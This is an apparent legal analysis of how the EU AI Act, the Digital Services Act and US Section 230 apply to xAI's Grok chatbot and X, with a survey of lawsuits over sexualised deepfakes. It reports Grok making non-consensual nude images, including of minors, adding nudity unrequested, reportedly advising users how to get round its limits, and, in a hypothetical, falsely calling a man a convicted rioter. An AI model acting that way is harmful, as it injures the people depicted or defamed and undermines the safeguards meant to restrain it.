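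XIUC's role is less certain. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe three possible positions for a platform. A platform that only passes on AI content made by others is neither provider nor deployer. A company that decides to use a system and what to use it for is a deployer, even if it has no technical control over the system. A very large platform that builds AI into its service can also be a provider, if it meets the ordinary definition of one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

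For @grok, XIUC is close to the first position, although X promotes the bot. For the chat inside X, XIUC looks more like a deployer, because it chose to offer Grok to its users under its own terms. Calling XIUC the provider of that chat is the weaker reading, because the chat still carries xAI's brand, even though X describes Grok as an enhancement of its own functions. That reading would also have the greatest consequences, because XIUC would have to make sure that the chat contained the notices and marks the Act requires. It could use xAI's technology for this but would remain responsible for the result.

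An ordinary X user, such as the guidelines' example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, is not a deployer. However, the guidelines treat any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional. X has paid some popular users a share of its revenue since 2023, so a user who relies on those payments for part of their income may have to label a Grok picture that an ordinary user could post without a label.

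### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that they inform people they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines expressly include bots on social networks. xAI has this duty for @grok.

A provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if that is obvious, but the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. It applies only if there is almost no doubt, and not if children or other vulnerable people may use the system. xAI therefore can't assume that everybody knows what Grok is. One prominent notice before a person's first exchange is usually enough, though a sentence in the terms of service is not. Many people first use @grok by tagging it in a thread, without opening its profile, so the simplest solution is to put the notice on the reply itself.

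The notice duty in Article 50(1) protects the person who asks the question. The guidelines exclude people who merely see a system's output, so the man whom @grok called a rioter would have no right to a notice unless he replied to the bot.

The guidelines add a requirement that would help him more. AI agents must disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If this applies to @grok, the account must name the company behind it, and he would know whom to sue. It is doubtful that it applies, because the guidelines mainly describe agents that book, buy or negotiate for somebody, though one of their lists mentions social media bots alongside "other AI agents". Article 50(1) itself mentions only the artificial nature of the system, so xAI could argue that the Commission has added a duty that is not in the law.

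### An edited photograph, duty by duty

Suppose a user in Lyon posts a photograph of a colleague and asks @grok to place her on stage at an extremist rally. @grok posts the result in the thread. The picture is not sexual, so the new ban does not apply, but several labelling duties do.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from | After a repost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the user that Grok is an AI, Article 50(1) | xAI as provider | 2 August 2026 | People who only see the repost have no claim to a notice |
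| Put a machine-readable mark in the picture and provide a way to detect it, Article 50(2) | xAI as provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | The mark should survive common changes, but X has no duty under the AI Act to preserve it |
| Label the deepfake visibly, Article 50(4) | Probably xAI as deployer | 2 August 2026 | A private person who reposts it owes nothing |

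The machine-readable mark can be a watermark hidden in the pixels, information attached to the file, or a combination of techniques. It must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' tools, as far as technically feasible. The provider must also give people a way to check a picture. Inserting a person into a scene requires a mark because it changes the scene's meaning, but minor edits such as cropping or colour correction do not. The duty also covers text, which is harder to mark because anyone can retype it.

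The visible label is instead for people scrolling through a thread, who don't run detectors. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic picture of the colleague at the rally fits this definition.

xAI might reply that everyone in the thread can see the request to Grok and so knows that the picture is false. The developer made a similar argument against Jess Asato in London, but it is weaker here. Under the guidelines, it can be enough that the picture would deceive children or inexperienced readers in the audience, and on X that audience is very large.

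It is unclear whether the deployer is xAI or the user. The guidelines define a deployer's authority as responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, including its outputs. That definition fits xAI, which decided that the @grok account would publish whatever the model made, better than it fits a user who typed one sentence. However, the user chose the photograph and the edit, which suggests that the user is the one using the system. If the user is the deployer, nobody has to label the image, because private users are exempt.

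The answer changes if the same user edits the picture with the button on X and posts it from their own account, because the user then decides to publish it. Under the guidelines, the platform may be the provider of the built-in AI in this arrangement, and the people who spread its output are the deployers. If the user acts privately, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to add a visible label, although xAI must still mark the file.

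A repost within X normally shows the original account, so it keeps any label attached to @grok's name. If somebody downloads the picture and uploads it again, that label is lost. The guidelines encourage platforms to preserve labels and marks but don't require it. Under Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, however, a very large platform may have to mark deepfakes prominently as a measure against systemic risks, whatever software made the picture. Any duty to catch the second upload therefore falls on XIUC under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act.

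None of this applies retroactively. The images that @grok posted in January 2026 need neither marks nor labels.

### Fact-checks need labels too

Article 50(4) also covers text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A deployer must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

This rule fits the original use of @grok well. When the bot replies in a thread about whether a photograph shows a riot in Paris, it publishes a factual claim about public security that no human has read first. The European Commission says the rule does not cover a chatbot's news summary if only the person who asked for it can see it. The same answer would therefore need a label as a public reply but not in a private chat. As the likely deployer, xAI would have to label most of @grok's answers about politics, crime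 or health.

For several years, X has let bot operators add a label that marks an account as automated and identifies the account behind it. Such a label beside every reply, with xAI's name on it, would largely solve the problem for text. It would also show on whose behalf the bot acts, in line with the guidelines. Images made with Grok have often carried a small Grok logo in a corner, but this is a poor substitute for a clear statement. Readers who have never heard of Grok won't know what the logo means, and it is easy to crop out.

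xAI may rely on X's labels to do its duty, but it remains responsible if they fall short.

Companies can make it easier to prove that they comply by signing a voluntary code on labelling, which has one section for providers and one for deployers that can be signed separately. The European Commission's (2026) list of 266 signatories, updated on 18 November, includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, but not X or Grok's developer, xAI, under any of its names. Staying out is legal, but xAI has to show by other means that its marks and labels are good enough, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office. The fine for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

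### Duties on the model itself

Article 50 regulates systems. The provider of a general-purpose model has separate duties under Article 53, which began to apply on 2 August 2025:

- keep technical documentation of the model
- inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks the model could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Models already on the market when these rules began, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4, have until 2 August 2027 to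 comply. Newer models have no grace period. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

A second voluntary code, from July 2025, helps companies meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. The safety and security chapter is meant for models with systemic risk, so xAI presumably expected at least one of its models to be in that class. xAI must still meet the duties on documentation and copyright, but it has to prove compliance in its own way.

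The chapter xAI did sign is of limited use against the kind of harm @grok has caused. It concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must also consider other serious risks, including those to fundamental rights, so the chapter has some bearing on sexualised images.

The duty to inform companies that build on a model may matter more for @grok. If XIUC were the provider of its own Grok-based system, xAI would have to tell it what the model can do and where it fails. XIUC would then find it hard to claim that it knew too little about Grok to assess the risks.

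### The ban on undressing tools

The EU's most direct response to the image edits is an addition to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited AI practices. The addition has applied since 2 December 2026 and has two parts.

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, even if the child is not a real, identifiable person. The law forbids placing either kind of system on the market, putting it into service or using it.

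Read alone, these points would ban almost every capable image model, because almost any of them can produce such a picture if someone tries hard enough. Paragraph 1a therefore narrows them. A provider breaks the ban only if

1. making such material is the system's intended purpose, or
2. such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

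The first case describes an app sold for undressing people, so Grok could fall only under the second. The Reuters reporters' test of January 2026 may be an example of a reproducible outcome, but the pictures would also have to show what the law prohibits.

That last condition excludes much of what happened on X from the ban. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, limit intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not affect partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. It would probably still allow the bikini edit of Julie Yukari's photograph and many of the images in the CCDH's estimate, which included swimwear. Data-protection law may forbid such pictures.

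The ban's standard for safeguards is also milder than that of the Amsterdam order, which has no exception for reasonable effort. Under the ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. xAI is not in breach if a determined user gets past good filters once, provided that it then fixes the weakness. This is more realistic than requiring perfection, but it leaves room for companies and the AI Office to dispute how many failures are too many.

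The companies argued in Amsterdam that it is illegal to test requests mentioning the ages of minors. But according to one recital, the ban should not prevent legitimate activities, including tests of a system's compliance, where national law provides a defence for them. In countries with such a defence, it is now harder for xAI to excuse the lack of testing.

### Does the ban reach the user, or X?

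The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making such material. The user in Lyon who makes a fake nude image of a colleague for private amusement is not a deployer, so the AI Act does not apply to him, even if he acts deliberately. His case is left to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce sexually explicit deepfakes and share them with the public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

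xAI also uses Grok, in the sense that it runs the account. But it runs @grok to answer requests in general, and the recitals exclude accidental generation from the ban on use. The case against xAI would therefore rest on its role as provider. A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, a larger share than under the Digital Services Act.

A host that merely carries an unrelated company's bot is outside the ban because it neither brings the system to market nor uses it. XIUC does more, since it offers its users the chat and the editing button, but offering access to another company's system is not clearly one of the three acts Article 5 forbids. Under the Act, a company that passes on a system already on the market is a distributor, and Article 5 does not mention distribution.

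The ban might still reach XIUC in two ways. If XIUC counted as the provider of Grok-in-X, it would have to ensure the safeguards itself. It might also be an importer, which the Act defines as an EU-based company that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company from outside the EU. XIUC is in Dublin, and Grok bears an American company's name. But xAI also offers Grok to Europeans directly, so it is debatable whether XIUC is the company that places it on the market. The recitals discuss only providers and deployers, which suggests that lawmakers were not thinking of importers. A court that followed the recitals would leave XIUC outside the ban and rely on the Digital Services Act to deal with it.

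### Who supervises Grok inside X

In most cases, national authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems. The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive power over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both, and over systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions for some regulated products and public authorities do not concern Grok.

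The standalone app falls into the first group, and Grok inside X falls into both. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. XIUC and xAI both belong to SpaceX, so the Office can investigate both companies without first deciding which of them provides the chat. If X had licensed its chatbot from an unrelated developer, the Office would supervise the developer, while a national authority, presumably the Irish one, would supervise X as deployer.

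The Office can demand information, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, inspect premises in the EU and make a company's promises binding. If a company refuses to comply, the Office can impose payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For Grok, an inspection would presumably begin at XIUC's offices, since the Office cannot inspect xAI's in the United States.

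The Act also applies alongside the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission is already investigating X over Grok. Under Recital 118 of the original AI Act, when a model is part of a very large platform, the platform's risk management covers it. The corresponding AI Act duties should then be presumed fulfilled, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. The 2026 amendment adds that the platform's risk assessment, its countermeasures and the independent audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI inside it.

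This is sensible if the platform has already assessed the risks, since it avoids a second assessment of them. But Vergnolle found that X left Grok out of its annual reports, so the AI Office would begin with documents that don't cover it. xAI could hardly rely on an assessment that X never made. The amendment expressly preserves the Office's power to investigate breaches afterwards.

The amendment's recitals allow the authorities to use information from a case under one Act in a case under the other only if the company agrees. So even if the Commission obtains xAI's test results in its current investigation of X, the AI Office may have to request them again, which could also slow the Commission down. The authorities must also take each other's fines into account when they punish the same conduct.

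### A new ban or better enforcement?

A good deal of evidence supports Vergnolle's doubt about whether Europe needed another rule. The Amsterdam judge used existing law to order xAI to stop within a few weeks, whereas the Commission has produced no findings in its Grok case under the Digital Services Act after more than ten months. A new prohibition may not help if the same institution enforces it at the same speed.

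Lawmakers reply in the recitals of the amending law that undressing tools had created an urgent need for an explicit prohibition, and that providers and deployers needed to know their exact obligations. The ban also applies to cases that the older rules handle poorly. The Digital Services Act does little about a picture that someone makes in the Grok app and never posts, or about a small undressing app with a few thousand users. Data-protection law covers both, but authorities usually act after someone has complained and, for a company outside the EU, often country by country. The ban requires safeguards before there is a victim, and for Grok one office can enforce it across the EU.

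For @grok, the critics have the better case. Its images appeared on a platform that the Commission already supervised, and many of them would be legal under the ban's definition of intimate parts. For the standalone app and for businesses that sell AI undressing services, the new rule fills a gap. In both cases, enforcement depends heavily on staff. The amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but it does not set a figure.

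## American law: Section 230 and the lawsuits over Grok

European law mostly starts with a duty, and the question is then which company owes it. In the United States, anyone who sues over a post on a social platform must first overcome an immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 with message boards in mind, protects online services from most claims over what other people write on them. It probably doesn't protect xAI from a claim over a post by @grok, but it probably protects X as long as the two are different companies.

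### What a defendant has to show

Section 230(c)(1) provides that no provider or user of an interactive computer service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "any information provided by another information content provider". A defendant therefore has to show that

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app,
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and
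3. the information came from another information content provider.

X Corp. clearly meets the first condition, and so does xAI, which runs the Grok app and uses X through the @grok account. A defamation claim meets the second almost by definition, because defamation consists of publishing a false and damaging statement. The difficulty is the word "another". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Several parties can therefore be responsible for the same sentence, and a company that is one of them cannot claim immunity by pointing to the others.

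Where the immunity applies, it is much stronger than the EU's hosting exemption. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to act. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though it knew about the posts, whereas in Europe that knowledge could have ended its protection.

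Section 230 also protects a host that removes content or accounts. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a federal court in California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* that X was immune from a suit by a user whose account it had suspended, even though X had allegedly let an AI system choose the account. If X suspended @grok or an unrelated company's bot, the operator would therefore be unlikely to win damages.

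### Roommates.com, Dyroff and Henderson

American courts decide whether a company helped develop content by looking at exactly what it contributed. In *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, Villanueva (2026) applies three earlier cases to Grok.

Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. To register, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose what they wanted in a housemate from menus the site had written. Two fair-housing groups sued for discrimination. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had no immunity for these questions and answers, because it had materially contributed to the alleged illegality by requiring users to answer. The site kept its immunity for an "Additional Comments" box, where users could write what they liked. Losing immunity only means that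 the case continues, and Roommates.com eventually won. Four years later the same court decided that the housing laws do not cover the choice of a housemate.

*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019) concerned a site with discussion groups on many subjects. Wesley Greer posted a question on the site about where to buy heroin, and the site emailed him when another user replied. He bought a drug that contained fentanyl and died. His mother sued over the site's recommendations and notifications, but the Ninth Circuit regarded these as "content-neutral tools" for communication. The company was immune because other users had written the content at issue.

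The defendant in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022) sold background checks compiled from court records. The claimants said it had condensed the records so badly that its reports misled employers, for example by leaving out that prosecutors had dropped a charge. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, let the case go ahead because the courts had supplied accurate records and, if the allegations were true, the company had introduced the errors itself.

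Villanueva considers *Henderson* the most instructive comparison for Grok, and this seems right. When someone asks @grok about a photograph, the model uses other people's posts and web pages to write a new answer. In doing so, it can introduce a false accusation even if every source was correct.

### One reply, three lawsuits

Suppose the first user in the riot example posted the photograph from Paris without naming anyone. The second user asked, "@grok is this true?", and @grok named the man on the left and said he was a convicted rioter. The man has no convictions and sues for defamation in an American court.

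| Defendant | Who else might have provided the accusation | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X Corp., while xAI is a separate firm | xAI | X Corp. is immune |
| xAI | The user, or a website that Grok searched | No immunity, unless one of them made the accusation |
| One company that runs both X and Grok | The user, or a website that Grok searched | No immunity for the reply |

X Corp. would have the easiest defence, because it only displayed an accusation that came from xAI. It would win even if the man had repeatedly reported the reply. X's promotion of Grok would probably not change the result, because advertising a bot does not contribute to the falsehood of a particular answer. X Corp. would be at risk if it had helped shape that answer, for example by asking for a system prompt that told Grok to identify people in photographs.

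xAI could name the user as the other provider, but the user supplied three harmless words and the earlier poster supplied a picture. It could also point to websites. If one of them had called the man a convicted rioter and @grok had quoted it, xAI would have a serious argument. If none had, the conviction exists only in Grok's answer and nobody else can have provided it. xAI would do better if the user had dictated the sentence and told @grok to repeat it.

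If X and Grok belonged to a single legal entity, it would keep its immunity for the photograph, because courts apply Section 230 separately to each piece of information. For the reply, it would be in xAI's position and could no longer name xAI as the other provider.

Keeping the companies separate therefore helps the host a good deal and the developer very little. Villanueva writes that "the same company" operates the platform, the model and the interface. That description fits the third lawsuit better than it fits the actual corporate structure, because a court would normally treat two sister companies as two providers. The group's statements in Brazil and Canada that xAI operates @grok would also help X Corp. in an American court.

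Even if X is immune, the man could still sue xAI for damages, and xAI can delete the post from its own account.

### Is a chatbot's answer its maker's speech?

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, remarking that AI can write poetry and polemics and so goes beyond selecting other people's content. Neither their statements nor his remark binds a court, but the wording of the statute supports them, since a company that trains a model and publishes its sentences seems at least partly responsible for creating them. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) also thought such output looked more like "authored speech" than neutral mediation.

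The opposing view is that a model is a tool that does nothing until someone uses it. The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that a chatbot, like a search engine, responds to a user's request with material derived from other people's writing. On this view, the prompt box resembles the open comments box on Roommates.com. Miers also worried that developers without immunity would face more lawsuits than smaller firms could survive.

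*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) offers some support. Google's automated preview of a legal document cut the text so that Colin O'Kroley's name appeared beside a mention of indecency with a child, which referred to the previous case on the list. A federal appeals court held Google immune, although its software had created the false impression. If a misleading automatic excerpt can still count as somebody else's information, perhaps an automatic summary can too.

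But Google had changed none of the words. Grok composes new ones, and its answer can contain a claim that appears nowhere in its sources. Villanueva accepts that X can argue Grok is a neutral tool when it only restates a question or finds other people's reporting, but thinks the argument is much weaker when Grok supplies a verdict that people are supposed to rely on. The fear of excessive litigation is reasonable, but it is a reason for Congress to write a new immunity, not a reason to ignore the word "another" in Section 230. If Section 230 protected xAI as well as X, the man could sue only the person who asked Grok "is this true?".

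Image editing is a harder case for claimants, because the user chooses the victim and often describes the result. xAI can argue that the user provided whatever made the picture unlawful. But the user had no nude picture of the victim until the model made one. xAI's position is weakest when Grok adds nudity that nobody requested. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) cites a journalist's August 2025 report that Grok Imagine had made topless videos of a pop star without being asked to undress her.

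As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, Fortune reported. In April 2026, Villanueva still found no clear rule from the courts for a platform that answers questions about its own users' posts.

In May 2025 a Georgia court issued the best-known American defamation ruling about a chatbot, which did not rest on Section 230. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. xAI could make the same arguments about warnings and care. The argument about belief would help it less, because @grok's replies reach strangers who may well believe them.

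### Suing over the companies' own promises

Villanueva would rather use consumer-protection law than argue about whose speech an answer is. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Villanueva objects that X may have encouraged people to check disputed posts with an unreliable tool, Grok. The FTC would not need to find a literally false advertisement, since a design that implies reliability can also mislead.

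A claim based on a company's promise has an advantage over a defamation claim because the company itself made the promise, so there is no other information content provider. The claim also avoids the question of who runs @grok, since X Corp. answers for X's rules and announcements, and xAI for its own policies and marketing.

State courts have recently accepted similar reasoning against social platforms:

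- In Virginia's suit against TikTok, a court in Richmond held that Section 230 does not protect a platform from claims over information it supplies itself, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports.
- On 10 April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts let that state's case against Meta continue, according to Crowell & Moring. The state accuses Meta of designing Instagram to make children use it compulsively and of misleading the public about its safety. The opinion appears in *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), part of a request to the US Supreme Court for more time, so Meta was presumably considering an appeal there.

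Neither case concerned AI-generated posts. But the state has now sued over Grok in the same city where the Virginia court ruled, and under the same consumer-protection act.

This approach protects people whom a company has misled, but the man @grok called a rioter may never have read xAI's marketing. Any penalties would normally go to the government. The FTC also may not want to bring such a case. In 2025 it challenged one firm's claims about the accuracy of an AI detector, but it also set aside a 2024 judgment against another AI company, saying the judgment burdened innovation. The states have been more willing to sue.

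Villanueva also proposes sending viral claims about wars and disasters to a human before the chatbot answers, or at least delaying the answer or adding a warning. Villanueva also says companies should stop presenting chatbots as tools for establishing what is authentic.

He admits that sending questions to a human would be difficult, because a platform would have to recognise the sensitive ones in real time. It could also increase the company's legal exposure, since fault is easier to prove when an employee has approved a false accusation. xAI would have to build the delay, because it controls the replies. The change in presentation is cheaper, but X would have to stop suggesting that Grok can settle disputes, and xAI would have to make Grok answer "I don't know" more often. Neither change would have prevented the image edits.

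### Who has sued whom

| Claimant | Defendants | Claim | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | X.AI Holdings Corp. | Defective design and public nuisance | A New York judge apparently ordered a transfer to Texas; she was contesting it in July 2026 |
| Jane Doe, for a proposed class | X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC | Sexualised deepfakes of women | Probably the case that a California judge refused to pause or move to Texas in about late September |
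| Three Tennessee teenagers, for a proposed class | X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC | Grok turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material | No known ruling |
| City of Baltimore | X Corp., X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and SpaceX | Unfair and deceptive practices under a city ordinance | No known ruling |
| Virginia and Oregon, in separate suits | SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and affiliates | Deception under state consumer law | Filed on 23 November 2026 |

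The individual claimants have mostly sued the developer's side and left out X Corp., while the governments have sued both. Section 230 is a likely reason. It would be X Corp.'s strongest defence if a woman sued the company for displaying a picture, but it does not pose the same problem for a government that sues over X's promises.

### St. Clair's case and the argument about Texas

Ashley St. Clair is an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she sued in New York on 15 January. She alleged that Grok had altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI had failed to remove the pictures after she asked publicly and privately. Law360 lists the case as *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026), after the holding company that then owned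 both X and Grok's developer.

St. Clair's lawyers chose legal theories that do not depend on treating xAI as a publisher. They call Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed" and a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. Courts have accepted design claims before, as in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The claim concerned Snap's design of the filter, not anything its users had published. In case a court decides that her claim is about publishing, St. Clair also argues, in a passage quoted by The Verge, that material generated by Grok is "xAI's own creation".

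xAI sued her in Texas on the day she filed. Her offence, in the company's view, was to sue in New York when her contract required a Texas court. The contract is sometimes taken to be X's user agreement, and X's terms have indeed sent lawsuits to Texas since 15 November 2024, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) explains. But X Corp. is not the claimant. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* names X.AI LLC, the developer, and Law360's description of the case in April attributes the terms to the AI company as well.

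xAI faces a difficulty whichever contract it relies on. Its own terms exclude Grok on X, where the pictures of St. Clair circulated. If it relied on X's terms, it would be enforcing a contract it was not a party to, and the revision that reportedly names affiliates took effect only in October 2026. St. Clair called the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying". In August, X.AI LLC was still asking the court to let the suit proceed.

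Even so, she has apparently failed so far to keep her case in New York. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) describes a July ruling in which a judge refused to delay the transfer of a woman's case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene. The report does not name the woman, but the court and the defendant match those in this case.

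California judges have been less accommodating to xAI. One refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen drew enough attention to the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Another refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over sexualised deepfakes, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. That case probably began with Jane Doe's *Class Action Complaint* (2026). A class action by victims is also harder to send to Texas than one by users, because some victims never accepted any terms.

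### The Tennessee teenagers

Three teenagers from Tennessee, two of them minors, filed their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in California on 16 March against X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC, but not X Corp. Miller (2026) reports in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that they allege Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material, and that the case could test how far Section 230 reaches.

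The pictures apparently came from other companies' apps that ran on Grok, not from @grok. That would explain why the teenagers left X out of the lawsuit, and it makes the case unusually useful for separating the developer's responsibility from the host's. xAI may argue that the app companies and their users provided the pictures. The teenagers can reply that xAI's model still generated them, whoever designed the app.

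Another proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI reuses abusive outputs to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If a court treats training as separate from publishing, Section 230 would be largely irrelevant to that part of the claim, but the claimant would need evidence from inside xAI.

### Baltimore's case against four companies

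Baltimore sued on 24 March. The city alleges that X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC develop and operate Grok, and that X Corp. distributes and promotes it, hosts what it generates and supplies the infrastructure through which people on X use it. It also alleges that X Corp. acted "jointly and in concert" with the developer in deploying Grok and making money from it. If Baltimore proved that X Corp. had helped to develop the images, X could no longer describe them as entirely another company's information.

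Baltimore's main argument is simpler and rests on the companies' own rules, which prohibited the kind of material that an account belonging to the group later published. X told its users that it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and allowed only consensual adult nudity. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that the policy on child exploitation could extend to computer-generated images. xAI's policy, in force since January 2025, prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. The city asks for penalties, restitution, the companies' profits and an order to stop.

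This is a good use of consumer law against X Corp., because users reading a "zero tolerance" rule would hardly expect X's own promoted chatbot to be the exception. Some of the evidence is weaker. The complaint says the companies promised that Grok's "Spicy" mode did not accept photographs of real people, but it cites an outside website that does not appear to belong to xAI. In a deception case, the city has to prove who made each statement. X could argue that a rule tells users how to behave and does not guarantee that everyone will obey it, although this is a poor excuse for @grok.

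Baltimore applied the national share of X users to its own population and estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents have accounts. It does not know how many of these residents saw the images, which could matter if the penalty depends on the number of people affected.

### The states

State attorneys general at first wrote letters. California's attorney general opened an investigation and two days later, on 16 January, demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing illegal images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week after that, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia sent xAI a joint letter. They wanted xAI to make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their posts. The Washington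 State Attorney General's Office lists the signatories.

Only xAI could meet the demand about Grok's capabilities. The demand about users' posts concerned a setting on X, so xAI would have needed X's help to meet it. The D.C. Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, mixed up the two companies in a different way, by naming X in its title although the letter went to xAI.

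Virginia and Oregon, which had both signed, sued in November. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that their suits are separate but similar and name SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI, the renamed developer, among the defendants. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), the press release announcing Oregon's suit, describes X and Grok as SpaceX products and uses "xAI" for the AI and social media subsidiaries together. In court, though, Oregon will have to show what each defendant did or why one should answer for another.

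Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. Like Jess Asato in London, it relies on Grok's system prompt, including a line that words such as "girl" do not necessarily imply a minor. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) also reports an allegation that Grok still makes such images and advises users on how to get round its limits.

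In January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that this was misleading because the standalone app and website could still do it, and this is the most interesting allegation for the division between the companies. X can answer, correctly, that the announcement named only the @grok account and Grok in X. But under consumer law, whether a statement is misleading generally depends on the impression it leaves, and many people who read that Grok had stopped undressing women would not have distinguished between the versions.

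SpaceXSI replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted. This does not really answer a claim that the company misdescribed its safeguards. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an injunction and the companies' gains. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. It would be small if the court counted only a handful of false statements, but 100,000 violations would bring it to $250 million.

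Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, had seen no news of California's investigation since January.

Minnesota passed a law against apps that digitally undress people in images, and xAI asked a court to block it. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was urgent. Techdirt has little sympathy for xAI but still thought the law was too broad because it also covered other apps.

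### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, gives people a faster way than a lawsuit to get intimate images of themselves removed if they were published without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the Act have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The request must be in writing and signed, identify the image, state in good faith that the person did not consent, and include contact details.

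The Act covers AI-made images of identifiable people if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from real ones. Like the EU's ban on undressing tools, it covers only nudity and sexual content, so most bikini edits fall outside it.

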